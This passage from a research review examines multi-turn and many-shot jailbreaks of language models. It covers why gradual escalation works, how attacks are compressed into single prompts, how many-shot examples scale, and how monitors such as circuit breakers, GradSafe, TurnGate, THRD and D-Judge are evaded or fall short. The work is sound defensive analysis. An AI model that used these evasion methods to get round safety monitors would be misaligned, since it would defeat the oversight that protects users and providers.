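Wei, Lee and Erichson applied the test to X-Teaming and to TROJail, which trains its attacking model by reinforcement learning. They used 200 harmful requests and allowed up to five turns. Among successful two-turn attacks, the horizon averaged 0.73 of the original length for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. For a two-turn attack, this fraction can only be 0.5, when the final query works alone, or 1, so more than half of these attacks didn't need the first turn. For longer attacks, the average was around 0.5 to 0.6.

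Few attacks in that sample had succeeded on the fifth turn, so the researchers ran X-Teaming again on 1,500 requests. This produced 111 five-turn successes, which needed an average of 51.2% of their queries, or about 2.6 out of five. When the researchers replayed failed attacks up to their highest-scoring point, they could also usually reach the same score with only part of the history.

The early turns may still have been essential for finding the later ones. Suppose a member of the book club asks the assistant about the novel's themes, then its main character, then what that character does in the last chapter. The member learns that she writes a letter, and asks about it next. Someone who already knows about the letter can start a new conversation with that question. Likewise, an attacker learns what to ask from the earlier turns, but the assistant doesn't need to read them again. Wei,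 Lee and Erichson make the same distinction between discovering an attack and recovering it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the accumulation hypothesis, at least in its simple form, because about half of the history turned out to be unnecessary. It fits the idea that the last preparatory steps matter most, as well as a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues that their classifier's output usually changed most when they restored just one turn before the final one.

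However, some attacks depend on their opening turns. In Russinovich and colleagues' swearing example, the third request was unlikely to work without the first. Averages across many attacks will include cases like this.

The figure of one half is also uncertain. The horizon depends on the judge and on replays that were each run only once, and a model's replies vary. Because the measure takes the shortest replay that works, luck tends to make the horizon look shorter. For example, if every replay of a five-query attack had a 50% chance of success regardless of its length, the shortest successful one would average fewer than two queries. Wei, Lee and Erichson suggest repeating each replay, which would help separate lucky successes from reliable ones.

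### The same questions in one prompt

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, removed the turns. They started with 537 conversations in which professional testers had jailbroken a model. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), puts all the tester's messages into one structured prompt, in the original order, and leaves out the model's replies. This reduced average length from 2,732 tokens to 1,096.

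The researchers tried three prompt layouts on each of four models. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. The researchers chose this threshold because it agreed best with human labels.

| Target | Original conversation | One prompt, range over three layouts | One prompt, best of three layouts for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
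| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |

Ha and colleagues report that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure compares three tries with the single prompt to one with the conversation, and they acknowledge that it is a best case. With one try each, the results are mixed. One of the three single-prompt layouts beat the conversation by 14.3 points on GPT-4o, but all three did worse than the conversation on Llama 3 70B.

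The conversation compares better with the single prompt on a stricter measure that counts only replies with the maximum score. The single prompt did worse on this measure in ten of the twelve combinations of model and layout. On GPT-4o mini, for example, the conversation reached the maximum score 31.7% of the time, while the three single-prompt layouts reached it between 15.6% and 22.9% of the time. Putting everything into one prompt seems to reduce the attacker's chance of getting a full answer more than the chance of getting something harmful.

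M2S shows that an attack doesn't always need separate messages, or replies from the model between them. But the order remains. The prompt still has the model answer the questions in sequence, so it has already written answers to the earlier ones when it reaches the last. The escalation may take place inside one long reply.

As in the replay experiment, the human testers had also done the searching in advance. Ha and colleagues found that some tactics became less effective in a single prompt. One of these asks the model to carry on after a refusal, so it needs a real refusal to respond to.

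A single prompt also lets a filter check all the questions at once. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that checks messages for harmful content, let through 66.1% of the original conversations but 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on the layout. Taking the best of three layouts for each conversation raised the figure to 71.0%, which again shows that extra attempts help.

### What changes inside the model

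If a few well-chosen questions can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, its internal processing presumably changes during the conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for that change in a model with circuit breakers, which are supposed to work even when an attacker finds a new way to ask.

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model which requests to turn down. Circuit breakers target the harmful output itself. Developers start with two sets of example exchanges, one harmful and one ordinary, and two copies of the model. They leave one copy unchanged and train the other. On the ordinary examples, training keeps the new copy's internal activations close to the original's. On the harmful ones, it pushes them away by minimising this quantity:

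ReLU(cos(*h*ₒ, *h*ₙ))

Here *h*ₒ and *h*ₙ are the activations of the original and new copies for the same text. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so moving the activations past a right angle gains nothing. A model trained this way becomes incoherent when it starts to produce harmful text. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' examples, it answered a direct harmful request with gibberish.

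Circuit-breaker training reduced the average success rate of single-turn attacks it had not covered to 3.8%, according to its inventors. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo 20 times on each of ten harmful requests. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% on the version with circuit breakers.

The 3.8% comes from a different study with different attacks, so it isn't directly comparable. The drop from 64.2% to 54.2% is a fairer measure, and it is small. The change also varied widely between requests. Circuit breakers cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for one request, but for another the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5%, probably by chance. The automated judge's verdicts on what counted as a success did not always match the researchers' own, so they studied five attacks they had carried out by hand.

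Their classifier, trained on 2,400 exchanges from each of the two sets used to build the circuit breakers, labelled tokens from unseen single-turn exchanges with at least 99.7% accuracy. In the model with circuit breakers, the activations for harmful and ordinary exchanges formed clearly separate groups. But when that model had read the whole conversation in a Crescendo attack, the activations for the final reply mostly fell among the ordinary ones, which may explain the failure.

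Circuit breakers act on activations that resemble those from the harmful training examples. If a Crescendo conversation keeps the activations in the "benign" region, the circuit breakers don't trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues are right to call this only "a possible explanation". To show that benign-looking activations cause the model to comply, a researcher would have to intervene, for example by pushing the activations back towards the harmful region during an attack and checking whether the model then refuses.

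*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examines three open models under the Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming attacks. As the conversations went on, harmfulness became easier to detect in the models' activations at the end of each turn. The signals related to refusal were less consistent and only weakly aligned with those for harmfulness. This suggests that a model may represent a conversation as harmful and still fail to refuse.

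The two findings could both be correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier learnt to recognise harm from single-turn exchanges, and it examined the words of the final reply. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* looks for signals in multi-turn conversations and at a different position in the text. Harm that builds up over a conversation may look different inside a model from harm in a single request. In that case, circuit breakers miss it because their training examples did not include it, and adding such examples might help.

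### What the experiments allow

The accumulation hypothesis has the least support. Long conversations full of repeated requests barely helped the attacker, and successful attacks often still worked with half their queries removed. But the surrounding text still matters. A typical five-turn attack needed more than its final query to succeed, and putting the queries in random order nearly halved the success rate on Llama 3.

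It is harder to say whether the organisation of the turns or the number of attempts matters more, partly because they may matter at different stages. Extra attempts help an attacker find a sequence of questions that gets past the refusals. That sequence may work because of the content and order of its last few questions, and anyone who has it can often reuse it without repeating the search. Counting failed attempts would therefore do little to stop someone who arrives with a finished attack.

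A cleaner experiment would give escalation and direct requests the same number of fresh conversations, and shuffle the early questions while keeping the last one in place. If shuffling made no difference, escalation would matter mainly as a way of finding that last question.

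## Which defences have been tested against gradual escalation?

By 2024, several defences had almost stopped the automated jailbreaks that researchers used as standard tests, most of which sent a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced testers at the data company Scale AI an ordinary chat window with no limit on turns. They produced 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, which Ha and colleagues later used for their single-prompt experiment.

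The study's main experiment covered four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B:

- circuit breakers;
- latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse even when something disturbs its internal activations;
- DeRTa, which teaches a model to refuse partway through a harmful reply as well as at the start;
- CYGNET, a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that uses methods related to circuit breakers.

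Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. They worked separately and had 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the successes.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
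| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

In their abstract, Li, Han and colleagues report attack success rates above 70% against defences whose reported rates had been in single digits. In these results, only latent adversarial training and CYGNET match both parts of that description, and CYGNET's developers supplied its figures for automated attacks. Circuit breakers held up somewhat better, and DeRTa had already done badly against the automated attacks.

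One likely reason for the gap is that refusal training mostly uses short, single-turn conversations. About 92% of the testers' successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. But the testers could also rethink their approach, choose among three randomness settings and pass a partial success to a colleague for another attempt. None of the six automated attacks used several turns, because Crescendo's code was not yet public. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from the extra turns rather than from human ingenuity or extra tries, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of rates directly.

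Most of the conversations did not use gradual escalation as their main tactic either, according to the testers' labels. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the dataset and counts 109 conversations under the tactic closest to Crescendo, compared with 156 that hid the harmful content in symbols or synonyms and 146 that asked for it directly.

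The testers also attacked a model after unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge rather than train the model to withhold it. They recovered answers to 22 of 43 biosecurity questions (51.2%), twice the rate of the six automated attacks combined.

All these rates are dated and describe one small model from 2024 with no filters around it. They are still useful because they show that automated and human tests can rank defences differently. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than circuit breakers did, but it did worse against human testers.

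### How much of the conversation a defence reads

The observation scope of a defence is the amount of text it checks, which can be one turn, a whole session or several linked sessions. If a filter in the book club's assistant checks one turn at a time, each question might look innocent on its own. A filter strict enough to block the question about the heroine's letter would also block members who were simply curious. A filter that checks the whole session can detect that the questions are getting closer to the last chapter.

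Checking a whole session also fails against the crossword attacker who asks each question in a new chat. To catch that attacker, a provider would have to link sessions, for example by account, but the attacker could then use several accounts. Linking sessions also means storing and analysing more of what ordinary users write. All the defences below work within a single conversation.

Microsoft, whose researchers discovered Crescendo, described its response to the attack in a 2024 post, *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*. Its standard prompt filters had missed Crescendo, which could not be detected from keywords alone.

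Microsoft made two main changes. It adapted its input filters to read the earlier conversation along with the latest message, which "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo" even though the detectors themselves were unchanged. It also added an AI Watchdog, a separate model trained on examples of attacks, to check both prompts and replies. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers take a broadly similar approach.

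Microsoft argues that a separate system avoids the influence of malicious instructions, but this seems too strong because the watchdog still has to read the attacker's text. In Gao's tests of small judge models, placing a one-sentence refusal before harmful text reversed many correct verdicts. Microsoft's post explains the design well but offers little evidence of how well it works, since it gives no success rates, false-alarm rates or delays.

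Later studies give figures, but some test defences harder than others. Most multi-turn attacks adapt to the target's replies, so they react to a defence whenever it changes or blocks a reply. A harder test uses an attacker who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to beat it.

### Why gradient-based detection proved fragile

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues tested a detector that needed no such attacker to fail. GradSafe, a method designed for single prompts, places a word of agreement, "Sure", after the user's prompt and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that word more likely. This set of changes is a gradient. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt *x* by how closely its gradient matches that direction:

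*S*(*x*) = cos(∇*L*(*x*), *g*)

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the word of agreement, and *g* is the average gradient for a set of harmful prompts. The calculation uses only the weights where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. It does not need a reply from the model, so the detector can act before the model writes any harmful text.

To apply this to conversations, the researchers scored groups of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. To measure how well the scores separated attacks from harmless conversations, they calculated the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, which would be 0.5 by guessing.

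With groups of three messages, the detector scored 0.98 on the human testers' attacks when the harmless conversations came from another AI model. It scored 0.76 when the researchers replaced those conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. At a threshold where the detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations, it wrongly flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

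Some of that difference comes from length, since the synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long and the real ones matched the length of the attacks. Some of the false alarms were also correct detections, because WildChat contains a few genuine jailbreak attempts, though a product's traffic would contain them too.

The results against the real conversations also depended on the attack, the model and the number of messages in each group:

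| Attack and model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human testers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The scores below 0.5 mean that the detector rated successful Crescendo attacks as safer than ordinary chats. Sheta and colleagues point out that Crescendo's questions are neutral and formal, while the harmful content appears in the replies, which the detector does not analyse.

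On Llama, reading more messages made the detector worse. The researchers think harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen, reading every message worked best, but only slightly better than guessing. So no single number of messages is best for every model, and reading more of them doesn't help if the detector measures the wrong thing. Three attempted fixes, including a reference direction built from multi-turn attacks, did worse than the original detector.

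The researchers did not test an attacker who knew the reference direction. Crescendo evaded the detector without being designed to, so testing such an attacker would hardly have made the result worse.

### TurnGate: blocking the reply that completes the harm

A monitor that reads the model's replies has more information. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, which reads the conversation so far, the user's latest message and the model's draft reply, then either delivers the draft or replaces it with a refusal.

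The aim is to block the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. Shen and colleagues write this turn as

*t*\* = min { *t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1 }

where *x*ₜ is everything TurnGate reads at turn *t*, *g* is the harmful goal, and Suff equals 1 if the information is enough to achieve it. If that never happens, *t*\* is infinite and every reply should pass. In the book club, a question about the heroine's letter does no harm if the assistant has drafted a vague answer. If the draft reveals what the letter says, and that gives away the ending, TurnGate should block it.

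To create training data, Shen and colleagues ran an automated attack that gathers information through innocent-looking questions, much like the crossword example within one chat. A model judged when the answers became sufficient. The dataset contains 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, with similar vocabulary in both sets. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, first on the labelled turns and then by reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for letting early replies through and blocking at exactly *t*\*, and penalised for blocking early, missing attacks and interrupting harmless conversations.

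| Monitor | Harmless conversations interrupted | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and replies | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
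| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. It also interrupted one in six of the harmless conversations, which were all deliberately difficult. One was a sociological discussion of drug trafficking, in which TurnGate passed every reply and three other monitors each flagged a different point. Ordinary chats would probably cause fewer false alarms, but this test doesn't measure how many fewer.

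Llama Guard missed almost every attack, even with access to the whole conversation and the drafted reply. Microsoft had more success when it gave existing detectors more context. The results probably differ because Crescendo usually ends with an openly harmful reply, while an attack that collects innocent pieces may never contain one.

The results from the two GPT-5.2 monitors also make the case for reading replies less clear. The monitor that read only the questions missed far fewer attacks than the other, though it interrupted twice as many harmless conversations. But the questions-only monitor was instructed to judge the purpose of the whole series, while the other was instructed to decide whether the current exchange produced harmful content. A monitor's instructions may therefore matter as much as how much of the conversation it reads.

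The researchers also ran the attack live against a model protected by TurnGate, so the attacker could go back and try another route after being blocked. The attack succeeded on 26% of the goals with five attempts and on just under 68% with 25. Against the next-best defence, it succeeded on about 77% with 25 attempts. This test is much harder than scoring recorded conversations, and it shows that TurnGate slows a persistent attacker more than it stops one. The attacker still had no information about how TurnGate worked, and it used the same method that produced the training data.

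TurnGate transferred only partly to new subjects. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. After training on cybersecurity alone, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% after training on chemistry. The share of missed attacks more than doubled for cybersecurity and more than tripled for chemistry, a loss that Shen and colleagues call moderate. In live tests on other benchmarks, TurnGate reduced attack success in 10 of 12 categories. It also helped when the researchers switched the protected model to Gemini 3.1 Pro and, to a lesser extent, when they switched the attack.

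The label *t*\* is an estimate, because an attacker who already knows some chemistry needs fewer answers than a beginner, and another judge might choose a different turn.

Wei, Lee and Erichson later retrained TurnGate with different limits on how far rewards from later turns could influence earlier decisions. After they adjusted the blocking threshold, the limit made almost no difference, and rewards from the current turn alone worked nearly as well as rewards from the whole conversation. This suggests that the monitor learns mainly from information about which turn was dangerous. It does not show that earlier turns are irrelevant, because TurnGate still had the full history as input.

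TurnGate runs an additional 4-billion-parameter model at every turn, and that model fits on a single H100 chip. Shen and colleagues call the delay negligible but give no measurement. The user also has to wait for the complete reply, because TurnGate must read it first.

### THRD: adding up risk without training

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a series of instructions for assessing each turn and uses a formula to combine the model's answers. The method requires no training.

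One assessment rates the latest message for risk from 1 to 5. Another reads the whole conversation for signs of escalation and calls it safe or unsafe. A third judges whether the assistant's last reply could help someone cause harm. The formula combines them like this:

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × Ω

*R* is the latest message's rating. Ω depends on two assessments carried over from the previous turn, one of the history and one of the last reply. It is zero if neither showed a problem and grows if either did. These older warnings count fully when the latest message looks harmless (*R* = 1), half as much when *R* = 3, and not at all when *R* = 5, because that message is alarming enough by itself. The total rises further if it has not fallen for three turns.

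Under THRD, the model replies normally when the total is 2 or less, answers under extra safety instructions when it is above 2 but no higher than 3.5, and refuses when it is above 3.5. After one refusal, THRD refuses everything else in that conversation.

Unlike TurnGate, THRD judges a reply only after the user has received it, so the result can affect only the next turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack. Their approach avoids checking every draft, but a reply that does complete the attack will reach the user.

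The researchers tested THRD on two small models. These are the results on HarmBench requests, with the rate of refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous:

| Model | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no defence | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
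| Llama 3 8B with THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

THRD kept attack success rates very low, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most 1.5 points. Removing the assessment of the history raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 26.1%, and removing the rating of the latest message raised it to 25.4%. THRD caught most attacks at the second turn, when the attacker first began to probe.

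XSTest consists of single questions, so the over-refusal figures don't measure the effect of the harshest rule, under which one false alarm shuts down the rest of a long, harmless conversation. If a system wrongly refused 1% of turns, independently of one another, this rule would shut down about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use. Removing it raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama only to 5.2%, which would be a better trade-off for many products.

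The choice of comparison defences also favoured THRD. TurnGate and several other multi-turn defences had already appeared, but Ma and colleagues state that no existing defence specifically targeted multi-turn jailbreaks. They compared THRD with two single-turn methods, applied to each turn separately.

THRD's largest practical problem is speed. Its assessments took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, using one consumer graphics card. Most of that time went to reading the conversation history. Faster hardware would help, but the history gets longer with every turn.

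X-Teaming and Tempest could react to THRD's refusals, but neither targets its instructions or scoring. Ma and colleagues warn that an attack might do better if it targeted these or spread its purpose over a much longer conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises THRD's design for reducing the conversation to a single score. It proposes separate checks on the user's intent, claims about the user's role, consistency and the final reply, any of which can block by itself. This prevents a reassuring result on one check from cancelling a warning on another, but each extra check can also raise false alarms.

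### D-Judge: misleading the attacker's program

Unlike TurnGate and THRD, which are designed to detect an attack, *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to mislead the program running it. If the attacker's judge scores replies wrongly, the program may abandon a promising approach, pursue a useless one or stop too soon.

D-Judge rewrites every reply before the user receives it, aiming to keep the meaning but make the reply sound more harmful to a judge. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times. Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter, another copy of Qwen3 4B, on pairs of replies with the same meaning but different scores from Llama Guard.

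They tested five attacks on GPT-4o with 159 HarmBench requests. Three of the attacks appear here along with the average for all five:

| Defence | Crescendo | Foot-in-the-Door | X-Teaming | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 24.1% | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, checking turns separately | 54.7% | 15.1% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| Neural Barrier Function, tracking the conversation | 75.5% | 17.7% | 64.8% | 50.2% |
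| Temporal Context Awareness, tracking the conversation | 76.1% | 19.5% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
| D-Judge | 12.0% | 5.0% | 17.0% | 8.6% |

The two defences that tracked the conversation did worse than a good filter that checked each turn separately. This is further evidence that looking at more of the conversation is not enough by itself.

D-Judge's reported results depend partly on attacks stopping early. Its rewriting would distort any judge's verdict, so Gong and colleagues scored the model's original reply at the point where the attack ended. Many attacks end as soon as their judge awards the top score, and D-Judge can trigger that score before the attack has succeeded. When the researchers made X-Teaming continue after a top score, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. That is still far below 73.0%, but an attacker could easily make the same change.

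Telling the judge that something might have rewritten the replies made no difference to the 17.0%. A better judge helped the attacker more. In a separate comparison with a different scoring scale, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was. These tests go further than most in giving the attacker some knowledge of the defence, but the attacker did not train a judge on rewritten replies, an obvious next step.

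D-Judge probably offers less protection against human testers like those at Scale AI, who can read the replies themselves and do not need a judge's score. Gong and colleagues also expect it to fail against attacks prepared on another model, because these need no further search.

The rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and tentative wording from the replies that users receive. As a side effect, this may make a harmful reply more direct or remove useful caveats from a sensible answer to a medical question. Replies still followed precise instructions as well as before, but their average score on a test of conversation quality fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with larger drops for writing and the humanities. A model also judged that test, so the rewriting may have distorted those scores.

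Another version makes replies sound less harmful instead. It avoids this problem, but X-Teaming succeeded against it 34.8% of the time.

The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts in ordinary conversations. For a 500-token reply, that adds about four seconds, plus the time to check the meaning.

### Retraining the model on conversations

A provider can also train the model itself to handle escalation, which avoids running a monitor at every turn. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) estimates how much each turn contributed to a successful multi-turn attack. It separates the final, openly harmful step from the earlier steps that made it possible, and writes different replacement replies for the two. The model then learns to prefer those replies to the originals.

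This training lowered the success of both multi-turn and single-turn attacks while general capability stayed strong. Leaving out the earlier steps made it less effective against both, which supports intervening before the final request. However, tests of general capability do not measure whether the model has also started refusing ordinary users' questions.

*TRACE* (2026) trains a model to reason about the conversation before it answers. The model looks for warning signs, weighs two hypotheses about the user, chooses how to respond and writes a reply to match. Training rewards it for scoring risk accurately, finding the right warning signs and acting consistently with its choice. In principle, this lets it answer cautiously where TurnGate could only pass or block.

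*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a separate model on human-labelled conversations to alert the main model to hidden intent, without changing the main model itself. The paper reports that attack success fell by 51.2%.

Ma and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of training conversations can cover what an adaptive attacker might try. The only convincing test of such training is to run the attacker's search again on the retrained model, because replaying old attacks mainly shows whether the model has learnt to recognise them. Still, if most successful attacks depend on their last few questions, as Wei, Lee and Erichson found, a model may have fewer dangerous patterns to learn than the variety of full conversations suggests.

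## Why do hundreds of fabricated examples override safety training?

Gradual escalation can stall because the model writes its own replies and may refuse. In a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes both sides of the example conversations, so the assistant in them never refuses.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Researchers first demonstrated this ability in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). The effect lasts only as long as the examples are in the context.

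Examples can show a model how to behave as well as what task to do. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether examples could make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers put up to 20 exchanges in the prompt, each showing an assistant complying with a harmful request, and then added a different request from HarmBench or AdvBench, an older set of about 500 requests.

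| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench | Vicuna 7B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 45% |
| 10 | 46% | 32% | 87% |
| 15 | 79% | 55% | 89% |
| 20 | 81% | 65% | did not fit |

Five examples had almost no effect on GPT-4, but ten had a large one. The small open model Vicuna took fewer examples to jailbreak, but its context window of 4,096 tokens could not fit 20.

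### The many-shot experiments

That limit soon disappeared as the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, according to *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. In this study, led by the AI company Anthropic and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues wanted to know what would happen with hundreds of examples.

They generated the examples with an internal model that had no training to be harmless, and shuffled them. Most of their experiments used Claude 2.0, Anthropic's main model in 2023. A classifier that detects refusals decided which replies counted as successes, so the rates show how often the model complied, not how useful its answers were. These are the results for four kinds of harmful question:

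| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anil and colleagues report that the attack failed entirely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. "Consistently" slightly overstates this, since the success rates at 205 examples range from 39% to 73%. But success was still rising in the longest prompts, at nearly 70,000 tokens, so the experiment did not reach a limit.

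Some behaviours took far fewer examples. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked ordinary questions, about eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user more than half the time. On yes-or-no questions about unpleasant personality traits, such as psychopathy, about 128 examples made all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the answer that showed the trait close to 100% of the time. The effect was therefore not limited to one company's training, but answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy is much less serious than giving dangerous instructions.

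The basic attack needed API access, which lets a developer write the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies. Chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users do this.

A separate group within the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with its own code and 200 HarmBench requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. PAIR, the next-best attack in HarmBench's published results for that model, had reached 2%. Different judges scored the two attacks, but when they disagreed, the judge for the many-shot attack was usually stricter, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the gap. Combining the examples with other jailbreaks raised the rate to about 40%.

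This was not an outside replication, but Russinovich and colleagues provide some independent support. They rebuilt the attack with fewer examples, and it also worked on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro.

### The power law

A success rate of 0% with five examples gives no warning of what will happen with 256. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful reply, which can rise a great deal before any harmful reply appears in a test. They found that it followed a simple formula:

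average of −log *P*(harmful reply | *n* examples) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

*P* is the probability of a particular harmful reply after *n* examples, and the average covers many prompts and questions. The negative logarithm turns a small probability into a large positive number, so a lower value means a more effective attack. *C* sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the value falls as the attacker adds examples. *K* is the lower limit that the value approaches as *n* grows.

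Take an invented case with *C* = 20, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. Using natural logarithms, the formula gives these results:

| Examples | Value of the formula | Typical probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 16 | 5 | about 0.7% |
| 256 | 1.25 | about 29% |

Each 16-fold increase in examples divides the value by four. The value falls smoothly, but a tester counting harmful replies would find almost none at 16 examples and enough to be a serious problem at 256.

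The formula averages logarithms, so the "typical" probability is a geometric mean, which can be far below the ordinary average. If the harmful reply has a 90% probability for one question and 0.01% for another, the ordinary average is about 45%, while the geometric mean is just under 1%.

The probability also refers to one exact wording. This matters little when the answer is "yes" or "no", but even a fully compliant model is very unlikely to reproduce a long reply word for word. The measured values for Claude 2.0 on the harmful questions ran into the hundreds. For long replies, the formula therefore shows whether the model is moving towards compliance, but not how often it complies.

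If *K* is zero, the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with *C* determining its intercept and α its slope. In the invented case, doubling *C* means the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach the same 29%, which is an obstacle only if the context window is too small to hold them. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the number needed to about 100. Safety training mainly raised the intercept.

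*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports the same kind of power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024.

### Model size, topics and role tags

Larger models needed fewer examples. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that α was greater in the larger ones, which means they learnt faster from the prompt, including from harmful examples.

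Their appendix complicates this explanation. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, they fitted a more detailed formula to one test of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. In that formula, α is the same for every model size, and larger models do better because their curves approach a lower floor. The formula did not work for the psychopathy questions, so larger models may be more vulnerable for different reasons on different tasks.

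The attack's success also depended on the topics of the examples. Anil and colleagues tested whether the examples had to match the topic of the final question. If so, an attacker seeking dangerous information would already need a supply of it. When the final question was about deception, examples about discrimination alone did not work, but a mix from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. For most of the other categories tested, leaving out the matching examples weakened the attack, but it still grew stronger as the prompt got longer.

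This suggests that the model learns something more general than how to answer one type of question. In the book club, a hundred exchanges that reveal the endings of detective novels might teach the assistant only that it can reveal those endings. If the exchanges also give away films, plays and football results, the assistant might learn that it doesn't keep secrets of any kind.

A provider probably can't stop the attack just by looking for repeated user and assistant labels, because the attack also works with other labels. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the two labels, translating them into another language and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the intercept but hardly affected the slope. The changed labels seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used only the standard ones.

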